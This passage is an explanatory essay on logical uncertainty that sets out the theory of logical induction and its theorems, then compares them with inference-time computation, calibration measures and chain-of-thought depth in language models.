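# Do beliefs improve with deliberation? Logical induction compared with inference-time computing in language models

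## How thinking can change a belief without new information

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a fact that follows from what one already knows but that one has not yet worked out. A student who knows a method for computing the digits of pi can, in principle, work out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit is even or odd. Until the student does the computation, they are unsure, and doing it would settle the question without any new information from outside. Logical induction, a theory published in 2016 by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes mathematically how a reasoner's probabilities for statements like "this digit is even" can improve as it computes for longer. Researchers can now measure something similar in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because many of them write out their reasoning before they answer,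 and experimenters can make that reasoning longer or shorter.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The digit example comes from the theory's founding paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues. The paper describes an onlooker who knows what program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. The onlooker might be unsure because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. This uncertainty is empirical, so only looking at the coin will remove it, and Bayes' theorem then gives the rule for revising the onlooker's probabilities. Or the onlooker might be unsure because the program computes the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi and they have not had time to work it out. In that case, thinking alone can and should change the belief.

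Most real questions involve both computation and observation. The first sentence of the 2016 paper uses the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a function connected with the prime numbers equals zero, as an example of a statement with much evidence but no proof. It has since been proved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found while working with the company's model Claude, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The hypothesis was already true before anyone proved it. Computation changed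 Alpöge's belief, while most other people changed theirs because they read an announcement, which is an observation. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves, so their beliefs depended partly on computation and partly on observation.

Thinking can also change a belief without settling the question. Someone who knows nothing specific about a distant digit of pi would reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7, and 20% after working out only that it is odd. In harder cases, the size of the change is not so easy to calculate. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. When the mathematician Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture, but they could not say by how much, and ordinary probability theory did not help.

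### Why the laws of probability leave no room for logical uncertainty

Let E be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and suppose that E is in fact true. Three lines then show that a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must already be certain of it:

1. If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B).
2. "1 + 1 = 2" implies E.
3. So P(E) ≥ P(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

The second line holds even though adding one and one has nothing to do with pi. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false, and if E is a truth of arithmetic, that cannot happen. If the digit is odd, the same three lines give probability 1 to "odd". Either way, the student who says 50% has broken a law of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues, who make the argument using the claim that the digit is a 7, note that the statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. The laws require certainty about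 every consequence of what one knows, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

The classical defence of the probability laws suggests that the student's 50% is a mistake. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the reasoner's own probabilities, that together lose money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used the threat of a Dutch book to argue that rational beliefs must obey the laws. Suppose the student will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is even. A bookmaker who has computed the digit buys the ticket if the digit is even and sells it if the digit is odd, so the student loses 50 cents in every logically possible world. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that safety from every Dutch book therefore requires omniscience, since the bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen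 and colleagues repeat the argument in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). No finite reasoner can meet this standard, which counts against the standard more than against the student.

Leonard Savage's axioms underlie much of the modern theory of personal probability. In a 1967 passage quoted in *How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019), he considers a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. To follow the theory fully, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox.

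The same passage opens Hacking's *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967). Hacking was among those who proposed relaxing the first line of the argument, so that P(A) ≤ P(B) binds the reasoner only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. The student may then say 50%, but may also say 3% or 97%, because the relaxed rule doesn't determine which probabilities are sensible before the proof. Logical induction tries to fill this gap with a condition on betting that is weaker than de Finetti's. It requires that no efficiently computable strategy with limited risk can make unbounded profit against the reasoner's probabilities.

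Garrabrant and colleagues collect a list of informal requirements for a good reasoner in this position from the earlier literature. If nobody knows a shortcut to the far digits of pi, the reasoner should give about a 10% probability to each claim that such a digit is a 7. The probabilities it gives to a program outputting 0 and outputting 1 on the same input should add up to no more than 100%, even before anyone has run the program. While working on a hard problem, it should also expect its later beliefs about the problem to be more accurate than its present ones.

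### Language models and computation at answering time

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words; a hundred English words are roughly 130 tokens. Developers train the model, a large neural network, on a very large body of text to assign a probability to every possible next token. To write, the model draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. Each token requires another pass through the network, so the amount of text a model writes is a reasonable first measure of how much it has computed. The computation a trained model uses to answer a question is called inference-time compute (or test-time compute), as distinct from the computation used to train it.

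A model that has to name the parity of the digit in its next token has a single pass to work it out. If it first writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer, each line becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can carry results forward as a person does on paper. At first, users got this behaviour by asking for it in the prompt. A reasoning model has been trained further to write a long chain of thought unasked, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the ones that scored well.

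The chain of thought gives the model no new information about the world, since every token in it comes from the network and the question. It is therefore comparable to the student's hour with pencil and paper, but only while the model works alone. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests models on four kinds of task, which differ in what feedback the model receives as it works. In mathematics it receives none. In programming it can run its code on examples supplied with the task, but what a known program does with a known input is a logical fact, which the model could in principle have worked out unaided. In tasks carried out through apps or a computer terminal, the replies give the model new information about an outside environment, so better results there reflect both thinking and new information.

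Experimenters have three main ways of adding computation at answering time. One is to make the chain longer, either by letting the model continue or by having it criticise its first answer and revise it. Revision can cut both ways, and Yang and colleagues write down the bookkeeping. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

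(1 − p)r − pd,

which is positive exactly when p is less than r/(r + d). Suppose revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains five percentage points from it. A model that starts at 80% loses four. Even a procedure that is twice as good at repairing as at spoiling can therefore harm a model that is usually right, because there is so much more to spoil.

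Another way is to run many attempts in parallel and keep one answer, chosen by a majority vote, a set of tests, or a model that judges the candidates. The probability of returning a right answer is the probability that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the probability of selecting a right answer when there is one. These two probabilities can be far apart. In the example of the digit of pi, if one attempt answers "even" and another answers "odd", one of them must be right, but the two answers give no evidence about which. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) treats selection as one of the method's two bottlenecks, along with the delay from generating many full solutions. How often at least one attempt succeeds is evidence of what a model can produce, but only weak evidence of what it believes.

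The last way is search guided by a checker, called a verifier. *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that give a complete solution one score from those that score each step of the reasoning. Best-of-N sampling needs only whole-solution scores, because it generates N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Step scores let the search intervene earlier. Beam search keeps a few promising partial solutions, extends each, and drops the weakest. Monte Carlo tree search branches out from earlier points and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. If the verifier is a separately trained model, it may add knowledge that the first model lacked, so an improvement no longer shows that the first model gained by thinking.

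Comparing these methods requires a common measure of the resources they use. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) counts total tokens, which include everything the model writes, separately from sequential tokens, which include only what it must write one after another. Total tokens track the amount of computation, and sequential tokens track the waiting time. Ten parallel chains that average 5,000 tokens, the longest of them 8,000, use 50,000 total tokens and 8,000 sequential ones. Yang and colleagues count every call to the model towards the budget, including the calls that judge or criticise answers. They allow up to 131,072 tokens for a single attempt at a mathematics problem, roughly the length of a long novel.

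### Measuring whether a belief has improved

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right, so it doesn't measure how sure the model was. To study beliefs, experimenters also need a probability for each claim, such as the model's stated confidence that its answer is correct, and a way to score those probabilities once the truth is known.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a probability of 70% turn out true. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is a perfect score. To compute it, one sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average probability and the share of claims that were true, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of forecasts in its bin.

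The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each forecast's stated probability and its outcome, with true coded as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only how well the probabilities rank true claims above false ones. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn true claim received a higher probability than a randomly drawn false claim, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

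Five invented forecasts show how far these measures can disagree.

| Claim | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | true (1) | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 90% | true (1) | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 85% | false (0) | 0.7225 |
| 4 | 80% | false (0) | 0.6400 |
| 5 | 75% | false (0) | 0.5625 |

The forecaster gave both true claims higher probabilities than any of the three false ones, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. Yet the average forecast was 85%, and only 40% of the claims were true. The ECE is 0.45 with all five forecasts in one bin and 0.51 with bins ten points wide. This dependence on the choice of bins is a known weakness of the measure. The Brier score is 0.3875, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time. The forecaster ranked the claims correctly but gave them probabilities that were much too high overall. Changing the five forecasts to 90%, 80%, 20%, 10% and 5% would keep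 the ranking and lower the Brier score to about 0.02.

A forecaster can just as easily be perfectly calibrated but unable to distinguish true claims from false ones. Assigning 40% to every claim in the table gives an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

Good calibration therefore cannot show that thinking helped. The student who gives 50% to "even" for each of a thousand far digits of pi is well calibrated, since about half of the digits are even. After computing them all, the student gives 0% or 100% each time, always correctly, and is still well calibrated. But the Brier score has improved from 0.25 to 0, and the AUROC, which measures how well the student's probabilities separate even digits from odd ones, has risen from 0.5 to 1. A model's calibration could even get worse while its answers improved, if longer reasoning raised its confidence more than its accuracy.

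Do a language model's beliefs become more accurate, better calibrated and more consistent with one another when it computes for longer on a question, as logical induction describes for an ideal reasoner? And does the model allocate its computation as if it expected further thinking to be worth the resources? Savage suspected that this second part of the problem had no consistent solution.

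## What logical induction proves about beliefs that improve with computation

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 70% must be willing to buy or sell its shares at 70 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues derive the whole theory from the condition that no fast betting strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profit at these prices, and they give an algorithm that meets it.

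### The prover, the prices and the traders

The theory divides time into an endless sequence of days, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A theorem-prover works through the consequences of a fixed set of axioms, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. By day n it has produced a finite list of theorems, and it never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture the list as a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs.

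The reasoner publishes new prices every day. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n, a fraction between 0 and 1. A computer program must be able to produce the whole sequence of price lists. The reasoner has to write its prices down because what it believes now is different from what it could work out if someone asked. For example, most people know at once that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even" is true, but they have to count when the row of ones is long.

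A trader is a program that reads the day number and past prices, then places orders to buy and sell shares. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time on day n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Its running time may therefore grow each day, but not exponentially.

Orders must also vary continuously with the prices. A trader may buy more and more of a share as its price falls from 60 cents to 50, but it may not jump from buying nothing to buying a whole share at exactly 50. Without this rule, traders could profit from some sentences at any price. Let χ be the claim that χ itself costs less than 50 cents today, which arithmetic can express. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, so traders profit by buying it. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, so they profit by selling. Under the rule, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must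 do neither at some price in between.

### When a trader beats the market

To decide whether a trader has beaten the market, we have to value its shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The theory does this using plausible worlds. A plausible world is any way of marking sentences true or false that agrees with the prover's list so far and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". In each plausible world, the trader's cash and shares have a definite value. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum but its possible gains have no limit.

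A trader can exploit the market even if the prover never confirms any sentence the trader buys. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but settle neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of 5 dollars. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the prover's list, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase and gain at least 5 dollars each time.

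A sequence of prices satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits it, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor. Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes one possible use. Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate if each proves that the other will, but a proof search with limited computation either succeeds or fails. A logical inductor's prices would give a program a degree of confidence that the other will cooperate while the search continues.

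The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the classical ban on Dutch books, which counted a reasoner as irrational for a single sure loss. The student who was unsure about a digit of pi failed the classical test by losing 50 cents to a better-informed bookmaker. That loss doesn't violate the logical induction criterion, because it happens only once. A reasoner violates the criterion only if a bookmaker can keep winning without limit, using a method for finding the winning bets that runs in polynomial time.

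How much ignorance the criterion allows depends on how hard the questions are. Suppose that on each day n the student prices the claim that the nth digit of pi is even, and always says 50 cents. A program can compute the nth digit in polynomial time, so a trader can work out each answer before betting and exploit the student. The student can safely keep saying 50 cents only if the questions are too hard for every trader. Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too large to write out.

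### A worked example

Consider a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although the axioms do not prove this for all inputs at once. Let φₙ be the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each φₙ is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the runs take longer and longer as n grows. Suppose the prover confirms φₙ only on day 2n, and the market prices φₙ at 60 cents on day n because its prices do not yet reflect the pattern.

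One trader buys a single share, waits for the prover to confirm it, and then buys the next share available:

| Purchase at 60 cents | Prover confirms it | Total profit so far |
|---|---|---|
| φ₁₀ on day 10 | day 20 | 40 cents |
| φ₂₀ on day 20 | day 40 | 80 cents |
| φ₄₀ on day 40 | day 80 | 120 cents |
| φ₈₀ on day 80 | day 160 | 160 cents |

The trader risks at most 60 cents, the cost of its first share, and gains 40 cents every round, so it exploits the market. Raising the price to 90 cents would not prevent this, because a profit of 10 cents a round still grows without limit. The total profit can stay finite only if the price approaches one dollar. If the trader makes 40 cents in the first round, then 20, 10, 5 and so on, its total profit never exceeds 80 cents, which the criterion permits.

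This trader bets that a pattern will continue, without running the program it bets on or needing an explanation for the pattern. For every pattern that a fast program can describe, some polynomial-time trader bets on it, so a market that no such trader can exploit must eventually reflect all these patterns.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

The logical induction algorithm (LIA) must set prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit. It first merges the traders into one, then chooses prices that the merged trader cannot exploit.

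A subroutine called TradingFirm merges the traders. It lists every pair of a computer program and a polynomial, and runs each program for at most as many steps as its polynomial allows. A program that does not finish in time makes no trade. Every possible trader appears somewhere on this list, and on day n the first n of them take part.

Some of these traders would risk unlimited losses, so a second subroutine, Budgeter, makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. It shrinks the orders of the copy with budget b so that the copy cannot lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. TradingFirm then adds up the orders of all the copies, giving weight 2^(−k−b) to the copy of trader k with budget b. The whole firm can lose at most 2 dollars, which is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b. If any trader exploits the market, then one of its budgeted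 copies does too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit, so the firm also exploits the market. LIA therefore only has to set prices that the firm cannot exploit.

The last subroutine, MarketMaker, knows how the firm's orders for the day will depend on the prices before it sets them. It looks for prices at which the firm has nothing to gain. Start with any trial prices V, and adjust each one by the number of shares that the firm would order at those prices:

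new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + shares of φ ordered at prices V)),

where selling counts as a negative order. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed point theorem applies, and some set of prices must remain unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the firm either places no order for a sentence, buys it at a full dollar, or sells it for nothing. None of these can make a profit in any world.

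Two invented traders illustrate such a price. At a price of p dollars, one orders 0.9 − p shares and has weight 1/2, and the other orders 0.5 − p shares and has weight 1/4. Their combined weighted order is 0.575 − 0.75p, which is zero at about 77 cents, where one trader buys exactly what the other sells. This price is a weighted average of the traders' own valuations, 90 cents and 50 cents. If a trader keeps betting against a real pattern, its possible losses eventually reach b dollars, and Budgeter then cancels every later order from the copy with budget b. Only copies with larger budgets and smaller weights remain, so the trader's influence on the price declines.

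MarketMaker approximates the perfect prices by searching through lists of fractions until it finds one that lets the firm gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. These gains total at most one dollar over all days. The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, so no trader can, and LIA is a logical inductor.

### Where the probabilities settle

The theorems hold for every logical inductor, not only for LIA. They assume that the axioms, written Γ, are consistent. The notation xₙ ≈ yₙ means that xₙ − yₙ approaches zero as n grows.

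The convergence theorem is that, for every sentence φ, the limit

P∞(φ) = lim Pₙ(φ)

exists. In words, the reasoner's probability for any given sentence eventually settles down. If the price of φ dropped below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low and sell high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. To count as exploiting the market, this trader would have to limit its holdings. If it bought ten shares in one dip, a hundred in the next and a thousand in the one after, it might profit every time, but there would be no limit to what it was risking.

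By the theorem of limit coherence, the settled probabilities obey the ordinary laws of probability:

- if Γ proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1;
- if Γ refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0;
- if Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ).

If Γ neither proves nor refutes a sentence, its limiting probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a sentence instead fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share for 50 cents, the next for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents, and so on, collecting unlimited shares for one dollar in total. There would always be a plausible world in which every share paid out.

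Limit coherence gives the logical omniscience that a finite reasoner cannot have, but only after infinite time. No program can compute the limiting probabilities, because a sentence has probability 1 exactly when Γ proves it, and no program can decide that for every sentence of arithmetic. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) found that this kind of problem is more general. Several natural ways of assigning probabilities in a language that contains arithmetic produce values that cannot be defined in arithmetic, and the most natural weaker proposal produces values that are definable but not computable. Logical induction remains computable because a program only has to produce the prices for each finite day.

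Good behaviour in the limit is also a modest achievement. A reasoner could give every sentence probability 0 and change that to 1 when the prover proved the sentence. It would end up giving probability 1 to exactly the theorems, but it would never have predicted anything. The more interesting results concern what a logical inductor believes before it sees the proofs.

### Believing the right things before the proofs arrive

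These theorems concern sequences of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on for which a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. A sentence can take much longer to prove or disprove than to write down, as with a claim about a distant digit of pi.

Provability induction is the theorem that, if every φₙ in such a sequence is provable, then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ 1,

and if every φₙ is refutable, then Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ 0. In words, the reasoner comes to believe each true sentence in the pattern by day n, however long the prover takes to confirm it. In the worked example the prover needed until day 2n, but the theorem would still hold if it needed until day Ack(n, n). Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

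The rate of one sentence per day is not important. The even-numbered sentences of a quickly written sequence form another such sequence, and so do the odd-numbered ones. Applying the theorem to both shows that the reasoner eventually keeps up with two sentences per day, and similar arguments extend this to n² sentences by day n.

Many sequences have no such pattern. If nobody can predict the digits of pi at positions Ack(n, n), then a list of claims that these digits are 7s will look random, with about one claim in ten true. To make this exact, let a weighting assign each day a number wₙ between 0 and 1, with an infinite total. A weighting can pick out a part of the sequence, such as the days on which φₙ costs more than 50 cents. A sequence of decidable claims is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted share of true claims approaches p under every weighting that a fast program can compute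 from the prices, subject to the same continuity rule as the traders' orders. The theorem on pseudorandom frequencies is that, for such a sequence,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ p.

So if those digits of pi are unpredictable, the reasoner eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to each claim that one of them is a 7. It keeps this probability until it has evidence about that digit, and then moves to 0 or 1. Provability induction is the special case in which every claim is true, so the frequency of true claims is 1 under any weighting.

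Related sentences also come to have related probabilities. Suppose that, for every n, Γ proves that exactly one of k sentences is true, and write φₙ¹, …, φₙᵏ for them. Then

Pₙ(φₙ¹) + … + Pₙ(φₙᵏ) ≈ 1.

For the program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, the sum of the probabilities of the three possible outputs approaches 100%, even if the reasoner cannot tell which is correct. A more general theorem covers any linear relation among truth values that a fast program can write down. For example, if exactly three of every seven sentences are true, the sum of the seven probabilities approaches 3. New discoveries may change individual probabilities, but the total stays close to 3.

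### Calibration and the need for feedback

Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is true and 0 if it is false, for a sequence of claims that Γ can settle. Under a weighting w, the reasoner's average bias up to day n is

[w₁(P₁(φ₁) − t₁) + … + wₙ(Pₙ(φₙ) − tₙ)] / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

If the weighted average error is positive, the probabilities were too high on average. By the unbiasedness theorem, this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often for every weighting that a fast program can compute from the probabilities. If the average converges, its limit is therefore zero. Calibration follows from choosing a weighting that selects, for example, the days on which the reasoner assigns a probability of about 80%. If the frequency of true claims on those days converges, its limit is about 80%.

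Unbiasedness is more demanding than calibration. A reasoner whose 80% claims were too often false could improve its calibration artificially by also giving 80% to claims it was sure of. But if a fast program could distinguish the two groups, a weighting could select either one and reveal the bias.

The condition about settling matters because answers may be correlated. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence of claims in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every claim in a block is true exactly when one unpredictable digit is even. The right probability for each claim in a new block is 50%. If the block of 1,000 is true, at least 90% of all the claims so far are true when it ends. If the next block of 10,000 is false, that share falls to 10% or less. A reasoner that correctly gave 50% throughout would look terribly calibrated at the end of either block.

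A stronger result holds when the reasoner gets timely feedback. Suppose the weighting picks out only questions spaced far enough apart that a polynomial-time program can work out the answer to each one before the next is due. (Formally, the questions fall on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and computing the answer to the one on day f(n) takes time at most proportional to f(n + 1).) Then the average bias converges to zero, even if the frequency of true claims never settles. The theory's strongest guarantee of unbiased probabilities therefore applies only where the reasoner could have learned from its previous mistakes.

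### What the reasoner expects of its later beliefs

Since a logical inductor has probabilities for sentences about computer programs, and a program produces its prices, it also has probabilities for claims about its own future prices. To state the theorems about these, one needs an expected value. For a quantity X between 0 and 1, such as a future price, define

Eₙ(X) = (1/n) × [Pₙ(X > 0) + Pₙ(X > 1/n) + … + Pₙ(X > (n − 1)/n)],

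which approximates the usual average more and more finely as n grows. Let m = f(n) be a later day, where a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n) itself. Then, for any quickly written sequence of sentences,

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ(Pₘ(φₙ)).

By the theorem of no expected net update, a logical inductor's probability for a claim today comes to equal the probability it expects to have later. It will not think that a claim is 30% likely today while expecting to give it 60% tomorrow, because it would already have raised its probability. This is a version of the martingale property. Large changes are still possible. A reasoner who gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" knows that computing the digit will move that probability to 0% or 100%, and the average of those outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is 10%.

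The equation describes the reasoner's own expectations, so an outside observer might still see a trend. A related theorem, preemptive learning, rules out some of these trends. If the price of every late enough φₙ rises to at least p at some time after day n, its price on day n must already be close to p or higher. Otherwise a trader could buy early and sell after the rise. An observer with far more computing power than any trader may still predict changes that the traders cannot.

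The self-trust theorem covers what the reasoner would believe if it learned its own future opinion. For any probabilities pₙ that a fast program can compute from the prices, again subject to the continuity rule,

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × I(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(I(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)).

Here 1(φₙ) equals 1 if φₙ is true and 0 otherwise. The function I is a softened test of whether the later probability exceeds pₙ. It rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a small interval just above pₙ. The sign ≳ means that if the left side is smaller than the right, the gap shrinks to zero as n grows. Dividing both sides by the expected value of I shows, roughly, that if the reasoner learned that it would later give φ more than 95%, it would now give φ at least about 95%, even if it currently thought φ unlikely.

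The softened test is necessary because some sentences refer to their own future probabilities. Let φ be the claim that tomorrow's probability for φ will be below 50%. If the reasoner learned that tomorrow's probability would be exactly 50%, it should conclude that φ was false, so it should not adopt that probability today. For sequences of such paradoxical sentences, a logical inductor's probabilities approach 50% so closely that no trader can predict which side of it they will fall on.

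Self-trust and no expected net update together explain why a reasoner would expect further thought to make it more accurate. Take an idealised reasoner for whom both hold exactly. Its probability for φ is p today and will be q later. Today's expectation of q is p, and if the reasoner learned the value of q, it would adopt it. The reasoner expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) if it answers today, and the average of q(1 − q) if it waits. The expected improvement is

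p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p² = Var(q),

the variance of the later probability. If the reasoner is at 50% now and thinks it equally likely to end up at 20% or 80%, its expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16. A reasoner that expected its opinion to stay the same would expect to gain nothing. A logical inductor only approaches these exact conditions over time, and nothing in the theory compares the expected gain with the cost of the extra computation.

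### The limits of the theory

Most of the guarantees describe what happens as the number of days grows without end, and don't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days, even if the first million days of prices are replaced with nonsense. A finite record of a reasoner's beliefs therefore cannot prove whether the reasoner is a logical inductor.

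There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and name a day after which φ's price would always be within that margin of one dollar if φ were provable. We could then decide whether φ was provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against smaller and smaller margins. If φ had a proof, the search would find it. If it had none, its price would settle below one dollar, so we would eventually find the price outside some margin after the day named for it, which would show that φ had no proof. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of arithmetic, so no such program can exist.

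Convergence may also be slow in simple cases. Suppose the prover in the worked example confirmed φₙ on day 2ⁿ instead of day 2n. The trader that bought φ₁₀ on day 10 would have to wait until day 1,024 to collect. If it then bought φ₁₀₂₄, it would have to wait until day 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues chose their traders to keep the proofs simple, and better traders could profit sooner, but the theorems set no useful limit on the delay.

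LIA is also extremely wasteful. It runs through an ever-growing list of traders, most of them useless, and finds its prices by brute-force search. It was never meant for practical use. Its counterpart is Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction from observations, which no program can carry out exactly but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a version with simpler traders and approximate prices might work in a limited field, but they don't test this. Simpler traders would also detect fewer patterns, so the theorems would guarantee less. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 paper that LIA's belief updates are not very transparent, so it is hard to identify why a particular belief changed.

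The most important limit for a comparison with reasoning models is that LIA cannot direct its computation toward a particular question. If someone wants to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is true (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes), LIA cannot focus on sentences that might settle it, or stop when the answer is good enough for the purpose. Savage had asked for a theory that accounted for the time and effort that thinking takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues list this among the requirements that their algorithm does not meet. They speculate that another program might manage the computation and consult a logical inductor about which mathematical facts were related, but no theorem covers this arrangement.

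### Five things to measure

The theorems suggest five properties to measure in a real reasoner that resembles a logical inductor. None of the five strictly follows for a finite system, because the theorems allow any behaviour over a finite time. A reasoner could also have all five without valuing further thought, which none of the theorems establishes.

1. Rising accuracy: on the same questions, the reasoner's Brier score falls as it computes for longer. The questions must stay the same, because a logical inductor that met a new unpredictable digit every day would go on giving 10% to "this digit is a 7", with an average Brier score of 0.09, however much it had learned about the earlier digits.

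2. Rising calibration: the gap between the reasoner's probabilities and the frequency of true claims shrinks with more computation, both overall and within any group of questions that is easy to identify in advance. The questions should not all depend on the same few facts, and the reasoner should have had feedback on similar ones.

3. Unpredictable belief changes: among all the claims to which the reasoner gives 70% at an early stage, the average probability at a later stage is still about 70%. A regression of the later change on the earlier probability should find no trend.

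4. Growing coherence: the probabilities of a claim and its negation come closer to adding up to 100%, as do those of several answers of which exactly one is right. This should happen even on questions that the reasoner cannot yet answer.

5. Trust in its own later beliefs: if the reasoner learns that it will give a claim at least 90% after thinking for longer, it gives the claim at least about 90% now.

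## Which parts of a language model correspond to a logical inductor

A logical inductor improves from day to day, so anyone looking for the five properties in a language model first has to decide which part of the model's operation plays the role of "day n". The theory is a year older than the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, so any match between the two is an analogy and not one of the theory's theorems. The four natural candidates are tokens within one chain of thought, parallel samples pooled by vote, steps of training, and long runs in which a model saves notes and checks proofs. The case for tokens depends on how a transformer computes.

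### Why writing more means computing more

A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token from the previous layer's lists for that token and earlier ones. Information therefore moves up one layer at a time, and the model has to choose its next token when it reaches the top. As He, Fan and colleagues explain in *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), a longer input makes this computation wider but not deeper.

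Each token the model writes adds depth, meaning more layers of work in sequence, because it enters the next pass at the first layer. In a network of 60 layers, an immediate answer allows 60 layers of work in sequence, while an answer after 1,000 tokens allows about 60,000. Only the token travels from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next, so the content of a chain matters as well as its length. For example, a row of dots adds no depth because it carries nothing the model has worked out.

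He and colleagues tested this on a task that seems to require working in order. A regular dodecahedron has 60 rotations that leave it looking the same. Given a list of these rotations, the model must name the single rotation equivalent to performing them all in order. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after every rotation solved lists of every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the completed list of running results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as the 1.7% expected from random guessing.

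Transformers trained to answer without writing out intermediate results could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. Models trained to write only some of the intermediate results stayed at chance. One pass can evidently combine several rotations, so that failure probably comes from the training rather than the architecture.

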